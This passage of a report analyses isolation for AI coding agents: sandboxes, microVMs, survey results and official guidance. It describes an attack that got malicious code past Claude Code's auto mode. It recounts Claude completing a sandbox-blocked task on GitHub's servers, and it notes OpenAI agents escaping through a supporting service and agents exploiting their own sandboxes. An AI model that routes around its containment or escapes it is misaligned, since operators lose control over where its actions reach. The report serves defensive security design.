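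Default settings probably matter more to them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, lists Claude Code's OS-level sandbox as opt-in and finds no sandbox in OpenCode, which relies on permission rules. Since 59 of the 68 agent users in the survey used Claude Code, most of them probably had a sandbox that was off by default. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, which protects even people who have never thought about sandboxing.

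### Complaints from people who have tried one

The 33 current and former users reported these difficulties:

| Difficulty | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Setting everything up again (settings, tools, logins) | 8 |
| Getting ports and local networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Initial installation | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes | 3 |
| A different operating system from the host's | 3 |
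| Usual host tools not working | 2 |

Slowness ranks low among the reported difficulties, which fits measurements showing that agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort, so convenience probably matters more for keeping users than for attracting them, though seven people are too few to prove it.

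### Twenty-three tests of convenience

Prasakis turned the three most common groups of complaints into 23 tests and ran them on five microVM products, including SideKernel. A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the job, however awkward.

| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
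| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The tie at 19 is misleading because every test counts equally. Docker's product failed four convenience tests: pasting an image into the agent's session, copying text out of it, reusing the host's Claude login, and notifying programs in the sandbox when a file changes on the host. SideKernel also failed the file-change test, but its other three failures concern security. It has no way to allow only chosen network destinations, no log of the sites the agent contacts, and no store for the developer's own secrets. If an agent has to install packages but must not send code anywhere else, a list of allowed destinations matters much more than a shared clipboard.

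Prasakis built SideKernel, one of the five products, and also wrote the tests and graded the results. The tests came from the same complaints that Prasakis designed SideKernel to fix, so it was bound to do well. The fixed pass criteria and yes-or-no grading limit the bias but can't remove it. The grading favored the competition at least once. Three rival products passed a test that required the user to bring in an outside file without typing a command on the host, even though they need such a command.

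None of the tests checks whether a sandbox can contain a hostile agent, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. Some of its conveniences also weaken its isolation. It automatically exposes on the host any network port the agent opens, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service. Its network switch blocks all outside traffic except to Anthropic's service, which Claude needs to work, but files left Cowork by that same route.

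### Fewer interruptions

At launch, Claude Code let the agent read files freely but asked the user to approve every edit, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, so Anthropic added an OS-level sandbox that lets the agent edit project files without asking and blocks network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

A firm boundary lets the user decide once what the agent may reach, rather than predict what a command will do at each approval prompt. Commands within those limits then need much less attention. Anthropic publishes a container configuration for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, without approval of individual actions. The same reasoning applies outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent that can only read a database much more widely than one that can also change production data.

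The two percentages don't show whether users make better decisions on the remaining prompts. Suppose a user would have seen 100 prompts without the sandbox and refused seven. With the sandbox, 16 prompts remain. If all seven bad requests are among them, the user should refuse nearly half of the prompts and has good reason to pay attention. If the bad requests are spread evenly, only about one remains, and the other six run without a prompt. The sandbox would limit the damage, but those six could still ruin files in the project.

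Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that most of their permission requests are for internet access. Cursor counts how often agents stop, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Both companies are measuring their own products, and fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean more finished work.

Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for problems instead of checking each step. This works only if they notice them in time, which becomes harder as agents write more complex commands or when several agents run at once.

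Claude Code's auto mode also reduces interruptions, without removing any of the agent's tools. But Willison (2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that reportedly got malicious code past auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked that command. Rehberger recommends a container, virtual machine or OS-level sandbox for any agent that runs unattended, and Willison agrees that a sandbox is the only safe option where an attack is possible.

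### What an agent loses

Internet access is the most obvious loss. Without it, an agent can't download a missing package or look up documentation, which may be why Cursor's agents request it so often. An operator can restore access to selected sites, but someone has to know which ones the task will need.

Agents can also lose tools developers take for granted. SideKernel runs Linux, so an agent inside it can't test a native Mac application or use certain Mac commands. *Custom coding agent sandboxing with nono* is one developer's account of problems with sandboxes that leave the agent on the host. The developer keeps the build caches for the Go programming language outside the project folder, and the sandboxes built into coding agents handled this badly. The developer eventually settled on nono, a separate OS-level sandbox, to apply the same rules to every agent.

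An agent in a sandbox also can't reach local databases or other services on the host unless the developer opens a connection to them, and it has to sign in again in each new sandbox. SideKernel avoids the repeated sign-in by reading the host's Claude login with the user's approval and keeping it in a credential proxy outside the virtual machine.

Graphics processors are hard to share with a virtual machine. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a laptop setup that uses containers when both the user and the agent need the graphics processor, and a virtual machine when the user wants full isolation. The agent gets access to the processor for one session at a time. Network traffic from the containers and the virtual machine goes through the same controls, so a task that needs the processor runs without a separate kernel but with the same network limits.

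Some agents also can't start virtual machines of their own. Willison asked Claude, running in the web version of Claude Code, to test SmolVM. Claude found that it was already inside a Firecracker virtual machine without nested virtualization, so SmolVM could not start. Claude then used a temporary workflow in the project to run the tests on GitHub's servers, which do allow virtualization. The operator had good reason to leave nested virtualization off, since the Januscape and Zapscape escapes both depend on it. But leaving it off didn't keep the work inside the sandbox, because Claude could finish the task on another service it had permission to use, without breaking out.

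### What a virtual machine gives back

Nagashima treats the strength of the boundary and the agent's authority inside it as separate choices. A Linux account without administrator rights gives the agent a weak boundary and little authority. Nagashima's open-source tool, KVM-Agent, creates an Ubuntu virtual machine in which the agent can act as root without a password, so the boundary is strong and the agent has full authority inside it. The agent can install a compiler, repair system packages or use desktop software without administrator rights on the host.

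A virtual machine can also run its own container engine. Many projects test their software in containers, and an agent running in a container may need the host's Docker control socket, with all its risks, to start more of them. *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, by Sekaran and Selajev, describes a private Docker engine that lets the agent build an image, run a test suite in it and delete everything afterwards without touching the host's engine. Docker argues that a sandbox without such features pushes work back onto the host and so defeats the purpose of isolation.

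If an agent damages a virtual machine, the user can delete it and create a new one. KVM-Agent is designed for one or more machines per project, so a mistake in one project doesn't affect another. Before deleting a machine, the user has to copy out any useful results, and files retrieved from a suspect machine need checking. Deleting the machine doesn't cancel any access tokens that an attacker has stolen from it, so Nagashima advises users to revoke them from the host.

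KVM-Agent gives up some convenience for this protection. It shares no host folders with the guest and gives it no access to the host's GPU, so any model running in the guest has to use the CPU. It shares the clipboard because users need to copy login links to a trusted browser on the host, but this may expose whatever else they have copied.

KVM-Agent's network protection is much weaker than its host protection. It leaves internet access on by default so that agents can download software and data. A firewall inside the guest blocks access to nearby devices, but an agent with root access can turn it off. An attacker could therefore steal the project's code or tokens without escaping from the virtual machine. A hospital would have to add network controls outside the guest.

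Nagashima's group has used KVM-Agent in four projects. One was the development of KVM-Agent itself, in which three virtual machines on older laboratory computers ran jobs in parallel. The group found the upkeep manageable. This shows that a small research team can work this way, though this one knew the tool well because it had built it. Nagashima leaves measurements of speed, setup effort and resistance to a compromised guest for future work.

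### Operating problems in Claude Cowork

The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, including the loop that queries the model, and no program outside could exempt Claude from the isolation. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it. A planted instruction or a careless approval can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

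Cowork's stricter design, which ran Claude's agent loop inside the virtual machine, was unreliable. Any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the whole product unusable, and Claude couldn't explain the problem because its loop was inside the failed machine. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now reply when the virtual machine crashes and help the user fix it.

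Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the code Claude runs can use. That seems right for the code, but a flaw in the harness would now expose the host. The flaws that let a project's settings run code before the user agreed show that a harness can have such problems.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers, programs that give the agent extra abilities such as querying a database, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit and could break when the virtual machine updated, and some had to communicate with programs on the host anyway. Anthropic now treats them like any other user-installed software, and administrators decide which ones to allow. Their permissions no longer depend on the virtual machine, so administrators have to trust each server they allow.

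Corporate security software still can't see inside the virtual machine. Some companies' compliance rules depend on monitoring every computer, so they could reject the product. Anthropic advises other developers to expect questions about this early.

File sharing was easier to adjust. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, with full write access, or with write access but no permission to delete. The last option suits many office tasks, where the agent has to edit documents but seldom needs to delete them.

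### Keeping the agent outside

Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, proposes much the same arrangement that Cowork ended up with. Claude Code, Codex or another agent runs on the developer's Mac as usual, but sends its commands to a separate Linux sandbox. Those commands can use only the folders the developer shares. The sandbox has no network access until the developer lists the allowed sites, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds any credentials.

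The alternative was to put the agent inside the sandbox, where it might change its own program or settings. Willison finds the boundary easier to check when the agent stays outside and only its commands run inside it, and the agent also keeps its existing login. But the protection depends on every command and file operation going through the sandbox. In his example with the coding agent Pi, the developer has to turn off Pi's built-in tools, which would otherwise work directly on the Mac.

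Willison mainly wants to make it safer to try cheaper models and local models, which make more mistakes and are easier to trick. Auto mode is a Claude Code feature, but an external sandbox can protect the developer's computer whichever model is in use.

The three prototypes accept the same requests, so a developer can switch between them without changing agents. One imitates a whole PC in software and needs only Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript. It is easy to install, but it imitates a 32-bit machine, which rules out much current software. Of the other two, one uses Apple's container software and the other uses the QEMU virtual machine monitor.

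### Four current products

Amiet compared four products for the security company Kudelski Security in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (November 2026). OpenShell and nono rely on kernel-enforced rules, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs. The details in this table come from Prasakis, Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code* and NVIDIA, which develops OpenShell. Landlock is a Linux feature that restricts which files a process can use.

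| Product | Boundary | Useful features | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| nono | Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock on Linux | The agent keeps using the host's own tools | Shares the host's kernel |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | Private container engine, list of allowed sites, store for secrets | Closed source |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | Open source, with a list of allowed sites | The user must choose ports before starting it and install the agent |
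| OpenShell | Landlock and seccomp | One readable policy file; works with several agents | The user must declare every network destination in advance |

The best choice depends largely on what the agent needs to use. nono suits a developer who builds Mac software, while Docker Sandboxes better suits a project that tests its code in containers. A developer can also combine two kinds of product. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) describes running OpenShell inside a microVM, so that OpenShell applies detailed rules and the microVM supplies a separate kernel. This leaves the developer two sets of limits to configure, and setup was already among the most common complaints in Prasakis's survey.

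Convenience is also a poor guide to how well a product stops attacks. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported a test of four sandboxes, including nono and the one built into Claude Code, against six kinds of attack. None blocked all six, though TNG judged each better than no sandbox. TNG had developed two of the four, so like Prasakis it was partly evaluating its own work.

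## What operators have chosen and what guidance recommends

Companies that offer agents to the public have to choose an isolation boundary and bear the losses when it fails. Several have published their designs and reasons. Anthropic has used a different boundary for each of three products: a user-space kernel, an OS-level sandbox and a full virtual machine.

### Anthropic's three designs

In the chat product claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. Many customers share those servers, which is the usual argument for using microVMs. Anthropic considered gVisor and seccomp well tested, so it focused its security review on the newer parts it had built around them.

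Claude Code has to work on the developer's files with the developer's tools, so Anthropic gave it a lighter boundary. Anthropic also expects users to understand the commands they approve, and notes that developers already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. The OS-level sandbox doesn't restrict reads by default, so on the laptop with the failing login tests, the agent could still read the cloud credentials, and only the network block would stop it from sending them out. If the developer approved a site that accepts uploads, the agent could send the credentials there.

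Cowork's users are office workers, many of whom can't read a shell command. Anthropic argues that a person who can't judge an exception shouldn't have to approve one, so the boundary has to be absolute and always on. It concludes more generally that isolation should match the user's ability to oversee the agent.

The rule is sensible, but it doesn't require a virtual machine, because an OS-level sandbox that allowed no exceptions would also spare the user the decision. The rule may also rely too much on developers, who can read commands but approve nearly all of Claude Code's prompts anyway. The better argument for Cowork's virtual machine is that two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel and would keep working after a successful attack, even if the agent became root.

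Most Cowork sessions now run in the cloud instead of on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a service that creates a temporary sandbox for each session and destroys it afterwards. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their own device before October 6, 2026 still run locally, with the code inside a virtual machine. The overview doesn't name the technology behind the cloud sandboxes, so customers can't tell from it whether each session has its own kernel.

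The local version filters network traffic inside the same virtual machine that runs the agent's code. The cloud version fixes this weakness by sending all traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reconfigure it. It also keeps tokens for connected services out of the sandbox. However, any local file the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers, and the infrastructure has to keep customers apart as well as protect each of them from the agent.

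### Docker, DeepSeek and hosted platforms

Docker gives each agent a microVM mainly because agents need administrator rights and a container engine of their own. The default setup weakens this isolation because the usual start command shares the current folder with write access, and Docker acknowledges that no boundary then separates the agent's edits from the host's files. Users can instead start a sandbox with no host folder. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes Docker's hosted version, which also uses microVMs.

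A technical group at the University of Cambridge is trying out Docker Sandboxes locally. Its *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* explains that its engineers' machines usually have cloud credentials, server keys and access to systems that can affect production. The group keeps each project's list of extra network destinations in the repository, so a colleague sees every addition during code review. Its reasoning is useful because Cambridge doesn't sell a sandbox, but the group calls the arrangement provisional and has not adopted it as a standard.

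DeepSeek offers its researchers four choices:

- reusable containers for short, self-contained jobs
- ordinary containers for software engineering and general tool use
- Firecracker microVMs for security-sensitive tasks and stronger separation between tenants
- full virtual machines for systems such as Android

Huang and colleagues' platform offers microVMs because sharing the host's kernel is not always appropriate for security-sensitive work. The person or program requesting the sandbox chooses whether to use a microVM, so a task they misjudge runs with the wrong type of isolation.

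DeepSeek doesn't rely on containers alone, even for ordinary tasks. The trusted servers that train the model are on a separate network from the sandboxes, connected only through one gateway. Network rules can allow one package registry and block another. The platform is built for training and evaluation, where a sandbox mostly holds a practice task. Its use of containers is therefore good evidence that they can handle everyday coding work at scale, but much weaker evidence that they are suitable for agents that hold a customer's secrets.

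Commercial hosting services have chosen microVMs more uniformly. Wu and colleagues name Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and the sandbox company E2B as platforms that use them. They also state, as a premise they don't test, that a host serving many tenants needs a stronger boundary than a shared kernel.

### Two designs for sensitive systems

The healthcare company that Maiti describes plans to run its agents in gVisor containers on Kubernetes. Each agent would have a credential proxy beside it and a short list of permitted network destinations. The company had not completed the migration to this setup when the paper appeared in March 2026. The nine agents it had audited ran on virtual machines in Google's cloud.

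Those agents therefore already had hardware-level isolation from the physical host. The audit on March 11 still found four high-severity problems, all credentials exposed inside the virtual machines. The company fixed all four that day but left some less serious findings open, including files containing tokens. An attacker who controlled one of these agents could have taken its keys without attacking the hypervisor.

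Maiti compares the planned design with eleven case studies from an earlier red-team study and counts nine as directly mitigated, but reports no attacks on the design itself. The paper's table supports eight, because one of the eleven cases describes helpful cooperation between agents and needs no defense. The defenses for two of the eight rely entirely on rules in the prompt, which Maiti considers the most brittle layer. The plan would also let some agents contact Anthropic's service directly, and files left Cowork through this kind of approved route.

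Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sets out a more detailed design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. It starts from the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent:

1. Code that the agent writes runs in gVisor or in Kata Containers, which puts each group of containers in a small virtual machine. The sandbox holds no credentials and normally has no network access.
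2. The agent itself has no direct route to the cluster's control interface. It sends each request to a gateway, which checks both the action and its details.
3. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and carry out approved requests.
4. The cluster applies some of the same rules again, in case the gateway fails. For example, both refuse to reduce a running service to zero copies.

In one design for infrastructure work, a separate agent reads untrusted logs and web pages and passes on a summary, so the agent that plans changes never sees the raw text. This could also help with medical records.

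Podala Narasimha did not test any of this on a running system. The evaluation consists of four attacks analyzed by reasoning alone and a table that matches ten threats to the controls meant to stop them. The paper reports no attack success rates or overheads, but it proposes experiments to measure them. It also provides no evidence that hardware separation is necessary, since it accepts either gVisor or Kata for generated code.

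An operator's cloud provider may determine that choice. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's managed Kubernetes service offers gVisor and Microsoft's offers Kata, but Amazon's has no managed sandbox of this type. A team on Amazon has to install one and keep it patched. It might reasonably pick whichever sandbox it can maintain, so its choice would be weak evidence of which boundary is stronger.

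### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on containers that share a kernel long before coding agents existed. In the April 2017 draft, Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone (2017) judged that most container software isolates applications effectively, but they advised operators to group containers by sensitivity and run only one sensitivity level on each host kernel. NIST published the final version, *Application Container Security Guide* (2017), that September.

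An operator could follow the draft's advice without giving every container its own virtual machine. For example, it could put all the agents that handle patient records in one virtual machine and all the agents that handle public code in another. Code that escaped a container could still reach other work of the same sensitivity, but it would need to exploit a second flaw to go further. This arrangement has less overhead than a microVM for each agent, and DeepSeek's setup, which already groups containers inside virtual machines, would roughly suit it.

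The broadest official advice on agents comes from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced it on May 1. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) recommends isolation where possible, separate domains for high-risk agents, and no write access to logs. It doesn't specify whether to use a container, a user-space kernel or a virtual machine for isolation.

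The agencies are much firmer about which tasks to give an agent. They say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data. Taken at face value, this advice rules out using agents in the hospital pipeline, however well they are isolated.

Britain's NCSC published interim advice on August 20, after several incidents in which agents acted without permission. It plans to replace this with formal guidance. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that agents should always run in a sandbox that controls their access to local and network resources. The NCSC also supplies two scales:

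- **Compute isolation** runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without any isolation, up to dedicated hardware.
- **Network restriction** has four levels, from unrestricted access up to no external network and a locally hosted model.

For especially risky work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust approach. It also warns that agents may find and exploit flaws in their own sandbox, so it advises using several layers of isolation and regularly checking each layer's configuration. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that operators should separate the agent, its supporting services and the model where possible. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through one such supporting service.

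| Guidance | Status | Advice on isolation |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's container guide, April 2017 draft | Superseded; voluntary for organizations outside government | One sensitivity level on each host kernel |
| Six-agency guidance, May 2026 | Recommendation | Isolate agents where possible and separate high-risk ones |
| NCSC advice, August 2026 | Interim recommendation | Always use a sandbox; dedicated hardware is the top of the scale |

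### Legal requirements for health data

None of this guidance legally binds private companies. The hospital's obligations come mainly from the Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The rule requires controls on who and what can access electronic patient data, records of activity, protection for data in transit and regular evaluation. Maiti describes the rule as technology-neutral, and none of the provisions the paper matches to agent risks requires separate hardware or a hypervisor.

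A hospital could therefore satisfy these provisions with well-configured containers, or violate them with a virtual machine in which every process can read the credentials. Maiti found no published regulatory guidance on healthcare agent security as of March 2026. NIST had started an agent standards initiative the month before but had not yet published implementation guidance. Payment-card and government systems come under separate standards, so what holds for a hospital may not hold for them.

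Some of the firmest rules apply only within the company that set them. OpenAI, for example, now requires virtual machines for high-risk and untrusted code.

### Testing the reasons for hardware-level isolation

Operators and their advisers give five main reasons for moving from a container to a virtual machine or separate hardware, and some are much stronger than others.

**Hosting several customers on one machine** is the most convincing reason to use stronger isolation than an ordinary container. These services let customers run their own code, so a hostile customer can attack other customers directly and repeatedly, without having to trick an agent. Researchers at Wiz reached customer data at two cloud services through container escapes. But Anthropic reports that gVisor, which doesn't need virtualization hardware, has been dependable in claude.ai. The evidence against letting customers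 share an ordinary kernel is therefore stronger than the evidence that only virtualization hardware can separate them.

Nearly every coding agent risks running **hostile code**, since any package it installs could be malicious. The danger depends on what the code could reach by escaping its sandbox. A microVM would not have stopped the leaks in the poisoned-repository tests, because the secret was already in the sandbox with the code. A separate kernel helps when the host or a neighboring sandbox holds something more valuable than what the code can already access.

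An agent's need for root access is a good reason to use a microVM. An agent that starts containers from inside an ordinary container often needs either extra privileges or the host's Docker control socket. A microVM with nested virtualization turned off avoids both. This reason doesn't apply to an agent that only edits files and runs tests.

Highly capable models can find gaps that an ordinary program would never look for, as the Siren tests showed. This is a reason to use stronger boundaries, but it also weakens confidence in all of them, including hypervisors. For tests of hacking ability, the NCSC's disconnected environment addresses the danger more directly because it leaves the agent no outside connection to exploit. Sometimes no containment seems sufficient, and Anthropic says it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could do too much damage.

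**Losses that can't be reversed** justify more care in general but are a weak reason to use virtualization. Nobody can recall patient records once they are public, but the records are more likely to leave through an approved connection than through the hypervisor. A virtual machine would not have saved PocketOS's database either if the machine held the token. Podala Narasimha's design addresses the harmful action itself by refusing deletions in production, requiring approval for other direct changes, and sending most changes through a review process that lets people undo them.

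### Three positions on the minimum

Some argue that an OS-level sandbox is enough when a developer supervises the agent, which is reasonable for an ordinary project with the network closed. The sandbox starts in milliseconds, lets the agent use the host's tools, and can restrict both file access and network traffic. The developer can also stop the task if they notice something odd.

This argument depends heavily on the product, however. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Alex Plaskett of the security company NCC Group studied coding agents on developers' machines and found that protections vary widely between products and operating systems. Supervision is also uneven, as the approval figures show. The argument no longer applies once the developer leaves the agent to run overnight or starts five at once.

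The second position is that every production agent should run in at least a container. Its main advantage is that files are out of the agent's reach by default, including any that nobody thought about. The official advice is compatible with this position but doesn't go as far, because a developer could follow the NCSC's instruction to use a sandbox without using a container.

A container that mounts the whole home directory and Docker's control socket protects the developer less than a strict Seatbelt policy would. Requiring a container as the minimum therefore makes sense only if the rule also excludes unneeded credentials and the control socket, and limits network access to a short list of destinations. Someone also has to patch the host's kernel promptly.

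Bhardwaj and Docker recommend microVMs by default. NVIDIA also prefers virtualization, and recommends that operators limit a sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't build up inside. The best argument for microVMs is that they can supply whatever Linux features the next task needs without exposing more of the host's kernel, and the extra server cost per session can be tiny.

Docker sells microVM sandboxes and Bhardwaj builds them, so neither is neutral. A microVM default would also get in the way of some work, such as testing Mac software or sharing a graphics processor. More seriously, an operator may neglect what is inside the virtual machine, as Maiti's audit showed. A team with limited time should probably remove the credentials before it changes the hypervisor.

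### The positions applied to three workloads

On the developer's laptop, all three boundaries can protect the cloud credentials if the developer configures them correctly. They differ when the developer forgets about a file, which makes the container the better default minimum. A microVM is worth using when the agent needs root or its own container engine, or when a kernel exploit on the laptop could lead to production systems, as at Cambridge. On a Mac, Docker Desktop already runs its containers inside a virtual machine, so a microVM adds less protection there than on Linux.

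None of the three positions solves the hospital's main problem, because they concern the barrier around the agent, and the patient records are inside that barrier. The six agencies would keep the agent away from those records altogether. If the hospital goes ahead, limiting which records each agent can read and where it can send anything would help more than replacing gVisor with a microVM. A separate kernel matters when agents with different levels of access share a server, and the grouping in NIST's draft would provide that separation with modest overhead.

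The company with many customers can rule out an OS-level sandbox or an ordinary container as the only barrier, because its customers would share one kernel. It can choose between gVisor and microVMs based on how much of Linux the agents need and whether it can rent suitable servers. Customers with exceptionally valuable data may justify dedicated hardware. With any of these options, each customer's agents also need their own credentials, and no shared service should let one customer's agents leave files for another's. OpenAI's package service let its test agents leave files for each other.
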